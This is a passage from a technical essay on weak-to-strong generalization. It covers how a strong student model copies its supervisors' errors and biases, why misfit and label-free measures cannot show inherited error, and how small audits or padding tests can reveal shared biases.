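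The other two columns involve labels from real people. In the gender task, the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the one the man wrote. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on test examples and 53.8% of the time on the 48 training examples. Prompting the model with their labels left much of its ability unused. This result is weak evidence about the kind of mistakes people make, because random errors at the same rate would have been just as useless. By the formula for random noise, a label that is 53.8% accurate counts as 0.076² of a correct label, so all 48 together count as less than one.

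The helpfulness data offer a fairer test, with about 2,000 training comparisons from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and chatbot answers. A model trained on the labels of single annotators was 2.5 points less accurate than one trained on its own labels. Wen and colleagues did not include labels with random errors at the human rate, so we can't tell whether the annotators' random slips or their shared biases caused the difference. The "correct" answers in the test set were also majority votes of four people. If all four favored longer answers, copying that bias would raise a student's score.

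Human ratings were also the standard in a larger experiment by the same team. They trained two versions of a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, one using a reward model trained on human labels and the other using one trained on ICM labels. The two did equally well on average, but the ICM version was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model judged them, and it may also have had human biases.

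### Matching human and model errors

Planted rules are much simpler than human judgement, so they are a poor guide to how harmful human errors are. In the experiment with long prompts, one cutoff accounts for every error. In the preference data described earlier, the rule "prefer the longer answer" matched only about 57% of people's choices. Burns and colleagues show that a student can quickly learn a rule that determines all the errors, but a weak tendency mixed with many other influences would take more labels to learn and do less damage.

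People can also already solve most of the tasks, so a student's pretraining text may contain the questions, or similar ones, with good answers. That could make the truth easier to recover than on a problem beyond human ability. To avoid this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label photographs for two networks that had learned from images without any labels. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, with PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42 respectively. So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining, though people had chosen and labelled these image categories too.

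*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) compares training methods using both small models and people working under time pressure as unreliable supervisors. Burns and colleagues proposed having third-grade children supervise a strong model, which would also provide real human errors. But children and small models probably fail on different questions, so a difference between the models they supervise could reflect the difficulty of those questions rather than the kind of error.

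A fair comparison would need human and model errors matched for both rate and difficulty. An experimenter could collect a label from a person and a label from a small model for every input, then sort the inputs into groups by how confident the ceiling model is about them. Difficulty has to mean difficulty for the student, since puzzles that people find easy can be hard for models. Within each group, the experimenter would pair each input that only the person got wrong with one that only the small model got wrong, and drop any left unpaired. The two label sets would then cover the same inputs, with the same number of errors at every level of difficulty. A third set, with the same number of labels flipped at random in each group, would show how often a student goes wrong on hard inputs when there is no rule to learn.

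The same student would train on each set, and the experimenter would measure how many of the supervisor's errors it repeats on new inputs. For the human set, people who did not label the training data should label the new inputs, so that the measurement doesn't count one annotator's quirks that the student has learned. The experiment would need only about 350 errors from each supervisor, or some 1,200 test inputs at an error rate of 30%, to distinguish a student that copies 70% of errors from one that copies 60%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating it with students of several sizes would also show whether larger students copy fewer human errors, as they do with the errors of small models.

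## Whether learnable errors can be detected without correct answers

The measurements of copied errors so far all relied on correct answers. Nobody will have those for tasks beyond human ability, so any warning would have to come from the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers. Misfit can be calculated from these, but it measures how well the student can learn the labels as a whole. Since correct labels are learnable too, misfit alone can't show whether the student has learned the supervisor's errors.

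### Two explanations for a low misfit

Suppose a student can use only the feature *u*, and its supervisor answers 3*u* + 0.1*v*. The student learns 3*u*, which leaves a misfit of 0.1² = 0.01. The table applies this to two possible correct answers.

| Correct answer | Misfit | Weak error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3*u* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2*u* | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

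The labels, the student and the misfit are identical in both rows. But the supervisor was almost perfect in the first row, while in the second it made a large error and the student learned nearly all of it.

The gain is also identical, because the student can represent both targets, and in that case the misfit theorem gives the gain exactly. The misfit can therefore measure how much the student improved, but not how much error it inherited. The rule for choosing supervisors in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* avoids this problem only because it also uses the supervisor's true error.

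The same holds for yes-or-no tasks. If the student and supervisor disagree on 2% of inputs, their accuracies differ by at most 2 points, but both could be near 99% or near 60%.

### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

Knowing the supervisors' accuracy would not be enough either, because the student's error also depends on which of their errors it can learn. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, with 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student can represent only one of these directions. It also cannot represent part of the target, which adds 2 to its error whatever labels it gets. If the student can represent only the direction with the smaller error, its total error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the direction with the larger error, the total is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors' 5.

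Li and Cai also show that adding a second supervisor can improve the labels and the student by different amounts. Suppose the student again uses *u* but not *v*, and can represent the target exactly.

| First supervisor's error | Second supervisor's error | Effect on the labels' error | Effect on the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* + *v* | 2*v* | Any mixing raises it above 2 | Falls from 1 to 0 if the student uses only the second |
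| *u* + *v* | *u* − *v* | An equal mix halves it from 2 to 1 | Stays at 1 |

The second row resembles the earlier graders who share a bias, here *u*, but make different slips.

In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open whether real supervisors show the same difference.

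### Two worlds with the same data

Li and Cai then ask what unlimited unlabelled data could reveal. In their main example, *u*, *z* and *v* are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. There are two supervisors:

*g*₁ = 2*u* + *z* + *v*

*g*₂ = −2*u* + *z* − *v*

The correct answer is *u*/2 + *v* in one world and −*u*/2 − *v* in the other. In both worlds, a student trained on *g*₁ learns 2*u* + *z* with a misfit of 1. The three features are uncorrelated, so each error is the sum of the squared differences in their coefficients.

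| | Correct answer *u*/2 + *v* | Correct answer −*u*/2 − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 1.5² + 1² + 0² = 3.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

Training on supervisor 1 makes things worse in the first world and much better in the second, and the results are reversed for supervisor 2. Any procedure that uses only inputs and weak labels behaves the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time.

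To see what is missing, write the supervisor's answer as *s* + *q*, where *s* is the student's answer and *q* is the part it failed to fit. Expanding the squares gives

gain = ‖*q*‖² − 2⟨*f*, *q*⟩

The first term is the misfit. The second measures how much of the target *f* lies in the part the student rejected, and computing it requires correct answers. Here *q* is *v*, so the gain is 1 − 2 = −1 in the first world and 1 + 2 = 3 in the second.

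An outside estimate of the student's ceiling, meaning its error after training on correct labels, can narrow the range of possible gains. If that error is at most *A* and the misfit is *m*, the gain lies between *m* − 2√(*Am*) and *m* + 2√(*Am*), a special case of an interval that Li and Cai derive. In the example, *A* and *m* are both 1, so the interval runs from −1 to 3, the two values in the table. The gain is certain to be positive only if the misfit is more than four times *A*.

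If the student could represent the target exactly, *A* would be 0 and the gain would equal the misfit, but the student's error could still be unknown. Suppose the correct answers are *u*/2 in the first world and −*u*/2 in the second. Supervisor 1 then produces a gain of 1 in both worlds, but the student's error is 3.25 in one and 7.25 in the other. The best mix of supervisors also differs, giving supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second.

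Comparing supervisors with each other does not detect the errors they share, because subtracting one supervisor's answers from another's cancels those errors. For example, if every annotator overrates long answers by the same small amount, their disagreements show only their individual mistakes.

### Knowing how the supervisor learned

Information about how a supervisor produced its answers can replace some of the missing correct answers. If the supervisor is known to be the best fit to the correct answers using certain features, its answers show the part of the correct answers that those features can express.

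That may still not be enough. In another of Li and Cai's examples, supervisor 1 fits the correct answers using only *u*, and supervisor 2 fits them using only *v*. Their answers are *u* and *v*, so the target must contain *u* + *v*, but it could also contain 2*z* or −2*z*. Both supervisors have an error of 5 in either case. The student's single feature is proportional to *u* − *v* + 2*z*, so training it on supervisor 1 gives a gain of 1/6 if the target contains 2*z* and −2.5 if it contains −2*z*.

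The difficulty is that the student's feature depends partly on *z*, and neither supervisor's answers give any information about *z*. For standard training rules such as least squares, Li and Cai prove that the data determine every gain if and only if no student's answer has a component in the directions that all the supervisors miss. The best mix of supervisors can still be chosen when the students' answers have such components, as long as the components are the same for every student.

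A weaker assumption is that several supervisors make unrelated errors. If there are at least three, and each one's errors are uncorrelated with the students trained on the others, the unlabelled data determine the best mix up to a single unknown number, but they don't determine the gain. Human supervisors are unlikely to satisfy either assumption. Nobody has an equation for how people's judgements depend on the truth, and if annotators share a bias that the student can represent, one annotator's errors will generally correlate with students trained on another's labels.

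### What a few correct labels can settle

Correct labels allow a direct estimate of the missing term, ⟨*f*, *q*⟩, which is the average of each correct answer multiplied by *q* for the same input. In the two-world example, the product is always 0.5 or 1.5 in the first world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second. If those are the only two possible worlds, one noiseless correct label is enough to tell them apart.

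The number of labels needed to find the sign of a gain generally grows with the noise and shrinks with the square of the gain's size. Judging many supervisors at once can take more labels. In Li and Cai's simulations, when the student rejected the same part of every supervisor's labels, getting all the signs right 90% of the time took about 100 to 110 labels, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When the rejected parts were unrelated, it took 175 labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256.

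Choosing the best mix of supervisors adds error proportional to the number of unresolved directions divided by the number of labels. The unresolved directions are the differences between the candidate students that the unlabelled data and any known training rules do not settle. With k supervisors, there are at most k − 1 such directions, even if the student's representation has thousands of dimensions.

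This can make weak supervisors useful even to someone who has correct labels. For normally distributed features, Li and Cai calculate exactly how much error is added by using correct labels to choose the mix of supervisors. Suppose there are 200 correct labels with a noise variance of 1, and the best mix of five supervisors would leave the student with an error of 0.2. Choosing the mix from those labels gives an expected error of about 0.22. If the target has an effective dimension of 100 in the student's representation, any method that uses only the labels has an average error of at least 100/200 = 0.5. With many more labels, the advantage disappears, because the supervisors' remaining error does not shrink.

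The formulas assume squared error and a linear learner that treats every supervisor's labels alike. They apply to full fine-tuning only as far as it behaves linearly, and Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. The negative result requires fewer assumptions, because even a more complicated student would receive identical data in the two worlds. A pretrained student's own predictions provide additional evidence, but they can't reveal a bias that the student shares with its supervisor.

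For classification, a small audit can show whether the student improved on its supervisor and help find the errors it copied. In the first worked example, the student and supervisor disagreed on 155 of 1,000 inputs, and the student was right on 120 of those. If one checked 50 of the disagreements, the student would be right on about 39, which is good evidence of a gain. Copied errors occur only where the two agree, so to find them one could check 100 of the 845 agreed inputs. The shared answer would be wrong on about 21 of these, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

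Random checks can also miss rare errors. If a supervisor is wrong only in a region that contains 1% of inputs, 100 randomly chosen labels have a 37% chance of missing that region entirely.

### Predictors that use no labels

Xue and colleagues predict how well students will do without using any labels for the task. They compare the two models' internal features on unlabelled inputs and calculate

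‖*P*s(*I* − *P*w)‖

where *P*w and *P*s are the projections defined earlier. This is the largest share of any pattern of answers that the supervisor's features miss and the student's features can express. Its square, times the average squared label, is an upper limit on the gap between the student and the same model trained on correct labels, apart from a vanishing term.

In the toy example, the squared measure is 0.40, while the student's actual error is 0.16. A second version of the measure, which applies the student's projection on both sides, has a square of exactly 0.16.

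Xue and colleagues tested the first version by fixing the student and varying its supervisor:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other text-embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole network |

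The measure had a strong rank correlation with the student's error in all three settings. Some of the smaller molecular models led to better students than larger ones did, probably because they had more rounds of pretraining, and the measure reflected this difference. Among the language models with smaller internal representations, the measure still predicted the student's error well, while model size predicted it poorly.

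This doesn't contradict Li and Cai's result, because Xue and colleagues assume much more about the supervisor: that it learned from correct labels using fixed features. Their measure also predicts only the student's error, while the student's gain depends on the supervisor's error too. Calculating the measure requires choosing which directions count as principal and how strong the effective regularization is. Tuning these choices to match the students' true errors would require correct labels.

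The assumption about training matters when, for example, the supervisor has the same features as the student but learned from labels that favor long answers. The supervisor's features can express everything the student's can, so with light regularization the measure is close to zero and predicts almost no inherited error. But the student can represent the preference for length and learns it in full. With human supervisors, a more basic obstacle is that researchers don't have the internal features needed to calculate *P*w.

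Other label-free predictors have failed on new data, in studies outside weak-to-strong generalization. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) tested statistics meant to predict how well different ways of combining two scores would select good answers. Two of the relationships looked useful at first, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.73. After the researchers added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlations fell to 0.02 and −0.14, and predicting the average every time would have been more accurate.

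Since simple errors may be learned first, another approach is to measure the complexity of what the student has learned. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested such measures, based on a model's activations and gradients, on pretraining checkpoints. The same measure could have a strong positive correlation with good generalization at one layer and a strong negative correlation at another. Even a reliable measure of simplicity would not show whether the student had learned the truth or a bias, since both can be simple.

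### When the trusted labels share the bias

Li and Cai's methods allow noise in the correct labels, provided it averages to zero for every input. A bias shared by the people who supply those labels breaks this condition, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Suppose the correct score is 2*u*, where *u* stands for quality, but both the annotators and the trusted experts give 2*u* + 0.5*v*, where *v* stands for length. The student can use both features. An audit against the experts' labels ranks two possible students in the wrong order:

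| What the student learned | Error against the experts' labels | True error |
|---|---|---|
| 2*u* + 0.5*v* | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2*u* | 0.25 | 0 |

The same audit could still estimate the gain correctly. If the experts' labels contain a bias *b*, the estimated gain differs from the true gain by −2⟨*b*, *q*⟩, where *q* is the student's rejected part. For a linear student, *q* is uncorrelated with everything in the student's space, so this term is zero when that space contains *b*. The audit could therefore correctly show that the student is better than its supervisor while counting the inherited bias as correct.

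Trusted labels from people with different biases are more useful. If the experts gave length a bonus of 0.2, their labels would differ from the annotators' by 0.3*v*, which would show that at least one group was wrong about length. It wouldn't show which group was wrong, or whether the 0.2 they share was also a mistake. Labels that don't depend on human judgement, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoid the shared bias, but they exist only for some tasks and might not reveal biases that matter in others.

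Researchers can also test for a suspected bias without knowing any correct answers, if they know that two inputs have the same correct answer. Suppose they pad answers with repetition that adds nothing. Any difference between the ratings of the padded and original versions must then come from error. If padding raises annotators' approval by 10 percentage points and the student's by 8, the student has learned about four fifths of that effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten answers for a similar purpose.

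Such a test finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for, and it misses any error that affects both versions equally. It also works only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is a reasonable assumption for repetition but not for the longer legal documents described earlier.
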